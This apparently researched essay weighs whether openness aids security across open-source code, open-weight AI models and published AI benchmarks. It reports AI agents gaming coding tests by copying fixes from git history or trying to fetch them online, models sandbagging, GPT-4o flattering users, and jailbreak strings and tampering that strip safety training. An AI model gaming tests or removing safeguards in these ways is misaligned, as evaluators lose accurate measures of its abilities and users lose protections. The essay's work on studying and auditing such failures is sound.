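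GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tested a way to reduce maintainers' work. According to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), the two companies turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), Microsoft's model searched the code, GitHub staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the flaws by hand and worked out how to fix them. The manual checks took an average of about two days per project.

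By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), compared with about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Fourteen of the 55 fixes had reached users in official releases. The comparison is loose because all six projects already received money from a GitHub security fund, and other projects might have fixed fewer. But the pilot supports one of its maintainers' statement that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended on maintainers' limited time.

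Organisations that employ people to fix their own code have moved faster. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities for one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. Firefox is open source, so publishing code doesn't by itself slow repairs, and the number of people available to write and test fixes matters more.

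### What the searches imply for the many-eyes claim

Supporters can argue that making code public did eventually help expose its flaws. Because the code was public, Anthropic and Unit 42 could search thousands of projects without an invitation from each developer, point to the faulty lines and suggest repairs. This fits the weaker form of Raymond's claim, that more scrutiny finds more flaws.

Critics can answer that the same code had been public for years, and that what changed in 2026 was the price of reading it. OpenBSD's 1998 code, for example, was just as visible in 2006. Owners of private code can also pay for AI searches. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Microsoft's AI search of Windows found 16 vulnerabilities, four of them critical, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's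 MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*.

The critics describe the past more accurately. Even if a large share of the AI findings turn out to be minor or mistaken, reviewers and earlier tools missed thousands of real flaws in public code, including code that experts had examined closely. Nobody should have assumed that public code had been thoroughly checked just because anyone could check it. The findings don't show that open-source software was worse than closed software, because nobody has published the results of running the same search on comparable samples of both.

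Supporters have a stronger case about the future, because volunteers, companies and universities can now search public code cheaply without its owner's cooperation. Attackers can do the same, so whether users end up safer depends on how quickly maintainers can fix the flaws people find. The figures for 2026 so far are not very encouraging.

Whether source code is public will also matter less if AI systems become as good at finding flaws in compiled programs as they are in source code. Unit 42's *Fracturing Software Security With Frontier AI Models*, published in April 2026, reported that the newest models were strong at finding flaws in source code but showed "only marginal advancements" over publicly available models on compiled code. It concluded that open-source software faced the greater immediate risk. It added that nearly all commercial software contains open-source components, so closed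 products share some of that risk.

Carlini and colleagues were more confident about compiled code. They reported that Mythos Preview could reverse-engineer closed-source programs, and they were preparing to disclose flaws to the makers of some of them. The two accounts may both be right, because Unit 42 measured improvement over older models, which could already do some of this work. Neither account shows how many more flaws a model finds with a program's source code than with only the compiled version.

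That ratio would be an updated value for Anderson's λ, which he put at 3 to 5 for searchers without AI. Researchers could measure it by running AI searches on an open-source program, some with the source code and some without. If the ratio is now close to 1, keeping source code private does little to hinder attackers, and outsiders can search closed products for flaws almost as well as open ones. Users of closed products would still have to wait for the vendor to fix the flaws.

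## Do published model weights get useful outside scrutiny?

AI models, like other software, can have flaws. A chatbot might, for instance, encourage a user to self-harm or help with something its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Supporters of open weights argue that this lets many people look for such flaws, as publishing source code does.

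Outsiders have used published weights to learn a lot about how AI models fail. But weights are far harder to understand than source code, and most published models probably get little independent study. A developer who corrects a model also can't replace the copies people already have.

### The many-eyes claim in the debate over open weights

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. The first signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. By 2 August there were 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

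The signatories argued that open weights let a "broad community of researchers and developers" examine models, identify vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They wrote that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The word "can" makes this hard to dispute, but comparisons of real products found no consistent difference between open and closed software in how often people report flaws. Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run these models. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter by claiming that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

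Meta has been less consistent. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had long favoured releasing weights, but in July 2025 he wrote that the company might need to be more careful about what it released because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). A year later Meta signed the letter. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) lists Zuckerberg among those who posted their support. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed because it agreed that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety.

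The letter combines two easily confused arguments, that outsiders can find flaws in an open model and that defenders can use an open model to protect other systems. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on closed ones had blocked some of the work. This supports the second argument, but it isn't evidence that anyone had checked the open models for flaws.

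AI researchers were already borrowing arguments from computer security in 2019, when OpenAI delayed publishing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news, released its work, arguing that attackers could build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to understand the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that this reasoning carries over from software. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because someone can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers install it automatically. Misuse of AI often exploits human habits that no patch can remove, such as trusting a familiar voice. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone.

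Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with people using AI to do harm, which can happen even if the model works perfectly. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to flaws in the models as well. They accepted that open source had done more good than harm for most software and AI until then. But they expected some future models to be too dangerous to release, at least at first, partly because flaws in AI models take longer to study, fixes are less complete, and flawed versions may stay in use after a fix exists.

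Others took positions in between. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that published weights make some kinds of scrutiny possible but don't guarantee that anyone will do it. They wanted to judge open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond closed models and existing tools such as web search, and found that most earlier studies hadn't clearly measured it. In July 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), recommended gathering evidence and watching for risks without restricting the weights of models available at the time. It also wanted to keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later.

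According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, some parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights by the summer of 2026, partly because China produces the best ones, but they had not asked for a full ban.

### Weights are numbers, not readable code

Mazin Gilbert, who runs an AI foundation within the Linux Foundation, said that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in open models, which also makes it possible to fix them (Cybernews, *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*). Everyone can download the weights, but that doesn't mean they can find the vulnerabilities in them.

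A model is built from a huge number of small calculations, most of them roughly of this form:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are input numbers, which at the first stage represent the user's text. The w's are weights, and f is a simple fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Each output feeds into further calculations until the model produces the next piece of its answer.

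A programmer reading OpenSSL's heartbeat code could, in principle, have seen that it never checked the stated length. But reading a model's weights reveals almost nothing about how the model behaves, such as when it will refuse a request. Each weight is a number, like 0.37, whose effect depends on millions of others. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion weights, so reading one per second would take more than 2,200 years.

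Developers often publish readable code for running the model, and outsiders can check it for ordinary bugs. But most of the model's behaviour comes from the weights, which are more like a compiled program than source code. Outsiders can run the weights, measure what happens inside them and change them, but can't simply read them. The training data and training code, which together produced the weights, are the closest thing to source code.

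Developers of the most used open-weight models keep both secret, according to Cybernews. Fully open projects, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, publish them along with the weights. This lets researchers study what causes a model's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of bias. Researchers need to compare a model with its training data to learn whether it absorbed a bias from the data or made it worse.

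*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety question that outsiders can't settle from the weights alone. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain documents from its training data. In some recent studies, this greatly reduced what models knew about topics related to biological risks. But one such filter was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, its open-weight model. It's hard to work out why, because developers often don't say how much data they removed or how much computing power they spent on filtering. The published gpt-oss weights don't include a list of the documents the filter missed.

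Published training data would also be hard to read, since large models train on trillions of tokens, but researchers could search it for particular topics or phrases.

Access to the weights may hardly help in finding some flaws. Anyone who uses a chatbot can notice that it is often rude. But a fault that appears only after one rare phrase might never come up in ordinary conversation, and examining the model's internal calculations could help expose it. So the extra effort needed to find a flaw without the weights, the equivalent of Anderson's λ for searching without source code, probably varies greatly between flaws.

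### How much study does a published model get?

Hugging Face hosts about two million open models, according to Krikorian. If 1,000 research teams each studied a different one every month, they would cover 12,000 a year, or 0.6% of the total. They could cover a much larger share of actual use, since many of the two million are modified versions of a smaller number of well-known models.

People often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, and this can weaken its safety training even when the purpose is harmless. So a careful study of a well-known original doesn't show whether thousands of modified versions are safe. Casper and colleagues list testing models on this scale as an unsolved problem, and note that platforms like Hugging Face can struggle even to identify the models that break their content rules.

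Casper and colleagues also examined what developers had reported about five kinds of safety measure that are particularly relevant to open weights. They looked at the most downloaded model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads, among those that had released language or multimodal models in 2025.

| Safety measure | Families whose reports mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
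| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Making copies and modified versions traceable | 0 |

Gpt-oss was the only model family with reported tampering tests. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained it to do harmful tasks to see how dangerous a modified version could become. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks but presented no comparable tests.

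Casper and colleagues point out that developers may have taken precautions they didn't report. The table covers developers' own work, so it can't show how much outsiders have done. But it shows that wide use and published weights don't ensure that anyone publishes a basic safety test. Outsiders who want to know how these models behave after tampering mostly have to run their own tests.

That can be expensive. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running the largest Llama 2 model took two specialised processors, together costing about $4 an hour. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model with 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as that Llama 2 model. If each weight took up as much memory as in Llama 2, the new model would need about 65 of the same processors. At the same prices, two weeks of continuous use would cost about $44,000. Developers can store weights more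 compactly, which would lower the cost, but retraining a model takes more computing power than running it. Only a well-funded laboratory can experiment freely on the largest open-weight models, so fewer people can scrutinise them this way than can read the source code of Linux, which takes only a laptop.

Researchers may also face legal problems. Casper and colleagues say that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise to leave good-faith testers alone, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

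The best-known models attract independent researchers. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the most capable of its time. But R1's fame probably explains some of that attention, and an obscure model with equally public weights may get none. A high download count doesn't show that a model is being scrutinized. People download gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss, more than three million times a month, but most of them presumably want to use it rather than study it, like most people who install curl.

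### What outsiders have found

Published weights have contributed to at least three useful findings about safety.

The first came from researchers who used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna, to calculate strings of characters that made the models obey requests they would normally refuse. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as Seger and colleagues describe. Studying open weights therefore revealed a weakness in closed models, but it also showed attackers that the weakness existed.

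Outsiders have also tested methods meant to stop people from undoing a model's safety training. Researchers who develop these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams tested them, even the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. A step can use many examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But rival teams have more reason than a defence's inventors to keep attacking it once it seems to work. Some tampering research didn't need published weights, because the researchers used services that let customers fine-tune companies' closed models.

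The third finding is about watermarks, hidden signals that developers build into a model so that people can later identify it or its output. Tests suggest that common changes, such as fine-tuning a model or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, can make current watermarks undetectable. A developer who relied on a watermark to trace copies of a model could easily lose track of them.

All three findings are about methods or weaknesses that many models share, whereas a typical CVE concerns a single program. They are more useful to people designing the next model than to someone running the current one. That is still a benefit, and it doesn't depend on recalling copies of the current model.

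People can also find serious flaws without the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. This fits Raymond's idea of users noticing symptoms, because the flaw showed up in conversation, where many people could see it.

Seger and colleagues similarly thought that open weights helped least with self-contained bugs, such as a faulty login or a data leak, which users can report without the weights. They thought open weights helped most with complex problems that nobody fully understands, including abilities that appear only after someone modifies a model, sometimes months after its release. Testers need to modify the model themselves to look for such abilities.

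### Testing whether weights help

In the experiments with code reviewers, researchers planted flaws and measured how often people noticed them. Researchers can do the same with AI models. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden fault and other teams try to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. It cites work by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues on auditing language models for hidden objectives, which are goals that a model has but doesn't reveal.

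Giving the weights to some teams and only a chat window to others would test how much the weights help, but a few teams can't settle the question. Suppose four of the five teams with the weights find the fault, and only one of the five without them does. If the weights made no difference and five of the ten teams were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 21% of the time.

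If the true success rates were 70% with the weights and 40% without, researchers would need about 42 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to plant several kinds of fault, or they would learn only how much the weights help with one kind. Even then, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

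Even if having the weights greatly helped outside scrutiny, developers could give researchers access without publishing them. Brookings, a US think tank, has argued that only a company's own staff examine the inner workings of closed models. Seger and colleagues suggested ways to change this, such as giving independently chosen auditors private access to the weights, or letting outside researchers fine-tune a model on the company's computers. Developers could also pay people who report unsafe behaviour, as bug bounty programs do for software flaws.

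The formula for many readers shows why this might work. If, to use made-up rates, someone who can only chat with a model has a 1% chance of noticing a certain flaw and an auditor with the weights has a 10% chance, then 200 people chatting would have about an 87% chance of finding it, and 20 auditors about an 88% chance. A small group with better access could therefore match a much larger crowd.

Private access also has weaknesses. A company may choose auditors who think alike, limit what they can do, or end their access when the results are embarrassing. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody outside the company can repeat earlier research on them. Safeguards can also prevent some studies. In one project, researchers simulated how people behave online, including abusive comments that most closed models would have refused to write. With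 published weights, researchers don't need anyone's permission, and they can return to the same model years later.

### A corrected model doesn't replace the old copies

When outsiders reported the problems with GPT-4o, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Customers didn't have to do anything, because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b. It could have stopped distributing the model and published a better one, but people could have kept using and sharing the copies they had. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

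Old copies are a problem for ordinary software too. People often don't know that their version is out of date, or find that the new one doesn't work with their other programs. Most users do want security patches, since a patch protects them and usually removes no features. But a safety update to an AI model may stop it from doing something its users enjoy. Seger and colleagues give the example of people who make nude art with an image generator and would lose this ability if they updated.

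The incentive to install a corrected model depends on whom the flaw harms. A clinic whose model sometimes recommends the wrong dose has good reason to install the correction. But if it has fine-tuned the old model on its own records, it may have to repeat that work and test the result again. It may also never hear about the correction, because its model could be a modified version of a modified version, and developers have no reliable way to trace all of these. Casper and colleagues say that charting how the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models with existing methods.

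Flaws in an AI model are difficult to correct. OpenSSL eliminated the Heartbleed flaw by adding a single comparison to its code. AI developers usually retrain a model on better examples, which may make a bad response rarer without eliminating it. A fault that comes from the training data, as many biases do, may be impossible to remove entirely.

Krikorian responds that being able to withdraw a model is less valuable than it sounds. A company can cut off only its own customers, and the criminals critics worry about may never have been customers. Many of the best open-weight models also come from companies outside the reach of US regulators. This is a reasonable reply to the fear of deliberate misuse, though OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt government-backed hackers who were using its models. Krikorian's reply doesn't address flaws that harm ordinary users.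 GPT-4o's behaviour affected OpenAI's own customers, and withdrawing the faulty version protected them.

But central control can also spread a flaw. GPT-4o's problems arrived in an update that OpenAI made for its customers. People running their own copy of an open-weight model would have kept the old version until they chose to change it. If they had found a fault, they could have retrained the model or added a filter without waiting for the developer. As with open-source software, this freedom is most useful to organisations whose staff have the skills to use it.

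### Attackers can use the weights too

Published weights also let users remove a model's safeguards. In software, defenders hope to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. But the safeguards on a downloaded model stay removable even if the developer later finds a better way to build them.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use the published work but couldn't have produced it themselves. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, so publishing its weights made the biggest difference to people who could afford a few dollars an hour to use it but not millions to train it. That group includes university researchers and many criminals. A government with its own AI laboratory gains less.

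Anderson argued that openness helps attackers and defenders equally, assuming that developers fix flaws as soon as people find them. Downloaded models fall far short of that condition because an attacker can keep using an old copy after defenders discover its weakness, and the discovery mostly improves later models.

Developers can reduce this disadvantage by getting outside scrutiny while they can still withdraw the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing larger and larger versions over several months and publishing the full weights after it saw no significant misuse. A developer today could first offer a model through its own servers, give independent researchers private access to the weights, and publish the weights once reports of serious flaws slowed. Some flaws would still appear only after publication, when far more people could modify the model.

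## Does publishing a safety test expose the faults in it?

Developers rely partly on tests to decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release. A safety test may check whether the model refuses harmful requests, or whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. If the test is faulty, a dangerous model may pass. Publishing the test lets outsiders look for mistakes, but AI models may then learn the answers.

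The best-documented faults are in tests of coding, mathematics and academic knowledge. These tests matter for safety because developers use them to judge how capable a model is, and therefore how much harm it could do. OpenAI, for instance, tracks coding ability under the Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Outsiders found serious faults in some published tests within six months. Other faults lasted a year and a half or more, about as long as the errors in a test that was mostly private.

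### What outsiders can check

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Its developers can publish some parts and keep others private.

| Published part | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Questions | Whether they are clear and cover what the test is meant to measure |
| Answers and scoring code | Whether right answers pass and wrong ones fail |
| Transcripts, which record what a model did | Whether the model solved the problem or found a shortcut |
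| Results for each question | Which questions almost every model fails, a possible sign of a fault |

Outsiders can also use published material in ways the test's developers didn't plan. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had software maintainers review solutions that five models had written for a coding benchmark. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many solutions that had passed the automatic tests.

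The main drawback of publishing a test is contamination, which means that test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. Developers collect much of that data from the public internet, so they can include a test by accident. Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests in general, but half of a test's requests were in its training data and it has learned to refuse all of those. It would score 85% on the test, so its rate of harmful answers would appear to be 15% instead of 30%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination would instead make the model look more dangerous than it is, which is a safer mistake.

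### Coding tests that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and the project's code from before the fix. The model has to fix the bug without seeing the tests that will grade its work. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems chosen from 1,699 candidates. Three experts had independently reviewed each candidate so that OpenAI could leave out the faulty ones.

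Many faulty problems got through. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only solutions with details that the task didn't require, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task never mentioned. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

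Those 82 problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share of faulty problems may be higher, because OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 often failed. A test that accepts wrong solutions makes a problem easier, so this audit would have missed most faults of that kind.

The experts in 2024 had read the same problems, but they didn't have o3's repeated failures to guide them. Those failures worked like the symptoms users notice in a program, which Raymond thought would lead people to bugs.

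The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software, which helped it guess what the hidden tests required.

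OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test built in a similar way. The next day, the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault was that tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. In one task, the original programmers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark had copied their tests from before they fixed this, so a model that wrote the feature correctly would have failed.

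A commenter on the post later audited the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this to the project but got no reply. In mid-June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its coding index, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, more than four months after the blog post. By then, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, identified 249.

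Publication helped here because an outsider could audit the test without permission. But the warning didn't stop people from using the test. Someone who reports a software vulnerability also depends on a maintainer to act, and a benchmark may have no maintainer with the time.

### Answers in the project's history

Another fault in SWE-bench let models look up the answers. The test environment included a copy of each project's git history, and the benchmark's developers thought they had hidden every commit made after the bug report. In 2025, a public report showed that they had missed some. An agent, meaning a model that can run commands by itself, could find the project's fix in the history and copy it.

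The SWE-bench team corrected the environment and said the problem had affected only a small share of runs. They had read many transcripts without noticing it, and thought only recent models had begun to exploit it. The fault had been present for up to two years, but for most of that time it may have had no visible effect. The team then began building a website for browsing the transcripts, so that more people would look at them.

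Transcripts are especially useful for finding this kind of fault, because a copied fix passes the tests just as a genuine one does. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, used an AI agent to examine transcripts from SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked access to later history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the company wasn't only publishing results that made its product look good.

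The model had looked up answers for about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking. The fault exaggerated the model's ability, but by much less than a reader might infer from the 63% figure.

Hiding the local history doesn't stop an agent from looking for the answer online. In one transcript in Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, an agent tried to download the project from GitHub and search its history. Restricting internet access prevents this during the test, but a model may already have learned the answer in training.

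### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Programmers who can check a coding test are easy to find. Humanity's Last Exam is harder to check because its 2,500 public questions cover more than 100 academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, as the two organisations and the test's contributors reported in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). A question generally qualified only if leading AI models got it wrong.

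This rule also favoured questions with wrong official answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The rule keeps 190 of the sound questions. It also keeps nearly all of the faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Expert reviewers then had to catch the faulty questions, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full.

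The organisers ran a public bug bounty on Humanity's Last Exam until 21 March 2025 and settled the final questions in April, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. In July, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points), as quoted in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people had made only five atoms of it, and that it is probably a solid.

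*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that a further 20% or so of the answers depended on how someone interpreted the question. The organisers checked a health, chemistry and biology subset themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. They put the rate for the whole public set at 15.4%. FutureHouse also had a commercial interest, since it had been testing its own product on these questions. Even by the organisers' lower figures, experts disputed a substantial share of the answers after the bug bounty had ended.

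FutureHouse needed the questions, answers and explanations to do this. The organisers could have hired the same experts before release, but they hadn't required anyone to check every answer so thoroughly.

### A private test with errors in 42% of its problems

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows what can happen when a test stays mostly private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024 with five public examples. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that mathematicians had reviewed each problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20. Epoch also paid people for finding errors. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, before its later audit Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems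 but cautiously assumed a rate of 10%.

In May 2026, an AI-assisted review by Epoch flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, out of the original 350.

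Second reviewers found errors in 5% of the problems in the 2024 sample. If 42% had errors, the reviewers caught only about one faulty problem in eight. This estimate is rough because the benchmark later grew and the 2026 review may have counted smaller mistakes, but the rate is low for experts whose job was to check the problems. If each extra reviewer also had a one-in-eight chance of noticing an error, five of them would find about half.

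Epoch, which developed FrontierMath, used AI to find these errors, so exposing them did not require publishing the test. Wider publication might have exposed them sooner. The table compares how long faults in each test took to become public.

| Test and fault | Who reported it | Time since release | Did they need published material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench: later fixes visible | Outsiders | About 2 years | Yes |
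| SWE-bench Verified: faulty tests | OpenAI, which had released it | 18 months | No |
| SWE-bench Pro: faulty tests | A blogger, then OpenAI | About 5 and 10 months | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam: disputed answers | FutureHouse | 6 months | Yes |
| FrontierMath: errors in problems | Epoch AI, which had developed it | 18–19 months | No |

Five cases can't show that publication speeds up discovery, especially when the tests differ so much in subject and difficulty. The times are measured to the first large public report, but outsiders had documented some of SWE-bench Verified's faults before OpenAI's audit. Like the data on code lifetimes, the table leaves out faults that nobody has found.

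AI's role in these audits may matter more than the release dates. OpenAI noted that newer models make faults in a test much easier to find. A private test's developers can use these models just as well as outsiders can, which weakens one argument for publication. But outsiders may be more willing to look for faults than developers who are proud of their test, and the public cannot know how hard a private test's developers have looked.

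### Faults in safety tests

People have found similar faults in tests that measure safety directly. "A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" (2024) examined earlier tests of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Some of those tests counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't refuse, even if its answer was vague or useless. This made many jailbreaks look more effective than they were. Earlier researchers had published their questions and scoring methods, so the paper could compare the scores those methods gave with people's judgments of the same answers.

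Researchers released TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. In early 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the right option in its multiple-choice version about 80% of the time without reading the question. A model could therefore score well without being truthful, by learning what correct options tend to look like. The developers responded with a revised version. Anyone could have found the fault from the published questions and answers, but this demonstration came more than three years after the test's release.

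Faults in scoring can also let an AI agent get credit for doing nothing. In July 2025, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for building tests of AI agents. According to passages quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, they found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted some empty responses as successes. This and related faults made the test overestimate performance by 38%. Another test, SWE-Lancer, didn't keep the answers properly separate from the agent, so an agent could score 100% without solving any task. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, changes to websites had broken part of the scoring and lowered the scores in that part by 28%.

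The checklist's clearest connection to safety is CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real software vulnerabilities. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to reduce the benchmark's overestimation of agents' performance by 33%. Several of them had built CVE-Bench, so this correction didn't depend on outsiders. For τ-bench and SWE-Lancer, they needed access to other teams' scoring code.

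An empty answer would be an even bigger problem in a refusal test. A model that returns nothing has refused every harmful request, so it gets a perfect score unless the test also checks that it answers harmless ones. Outsiders can spot this fault from the scoring code without seeing the questions.

The large audits by OpenAI and Epoch in 2026 covered coding and mathematics tests, and the error rates they found may not apply to safety tests. These could contain more errors, because experts often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, whereas a mathematics problem usually has one right answer.

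### Publishing only part of a test

Developers can publish part of a safety test. Scoring code is often the easiest part to release, because outsiders can test it with questions they make up themselves. But some faults appear only when the code is run on real questions, as in the SWE-bench tasks whose tests required a particular function name.

A public sample of questions can reveal how common errors are. Epoch has published 12 FrontierMath problems, with records of models' attempts at them. If errors affect 42% of a test's problems, a random sample of 12 has a 99.9% chance of including at least one faulty problem, though someone still has to notice the error. If developers instead publish the problems they have checked most carefully, the sample will make the rest look better than they are.

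Keeping some questions private also helps detect contamination. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned some of the answers. Humanity's Last Exam has private questions for this purpose.

FrontierMath allows a similar comparison because OpenAI, which paid for the test, had only part of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers but the solutions to only 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. On the hardest tier, however, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in the easier tiers only if the gap were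 about 21 percentage points. A private set therefore needs to be fairly large to reveal moderate contamination.

OpenAI's access also shows why it matters who sees a private test. A company whose models take the test has a reason to report questions that unfairly lower its scores, but less reason to report those that raise them. Independent auditors, who don't have that conflict, could examine every question under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate without revealing the questions. As with private access to model weights, the result depends on who chooses the auditors and whether they are free to publish unfavorable findings.

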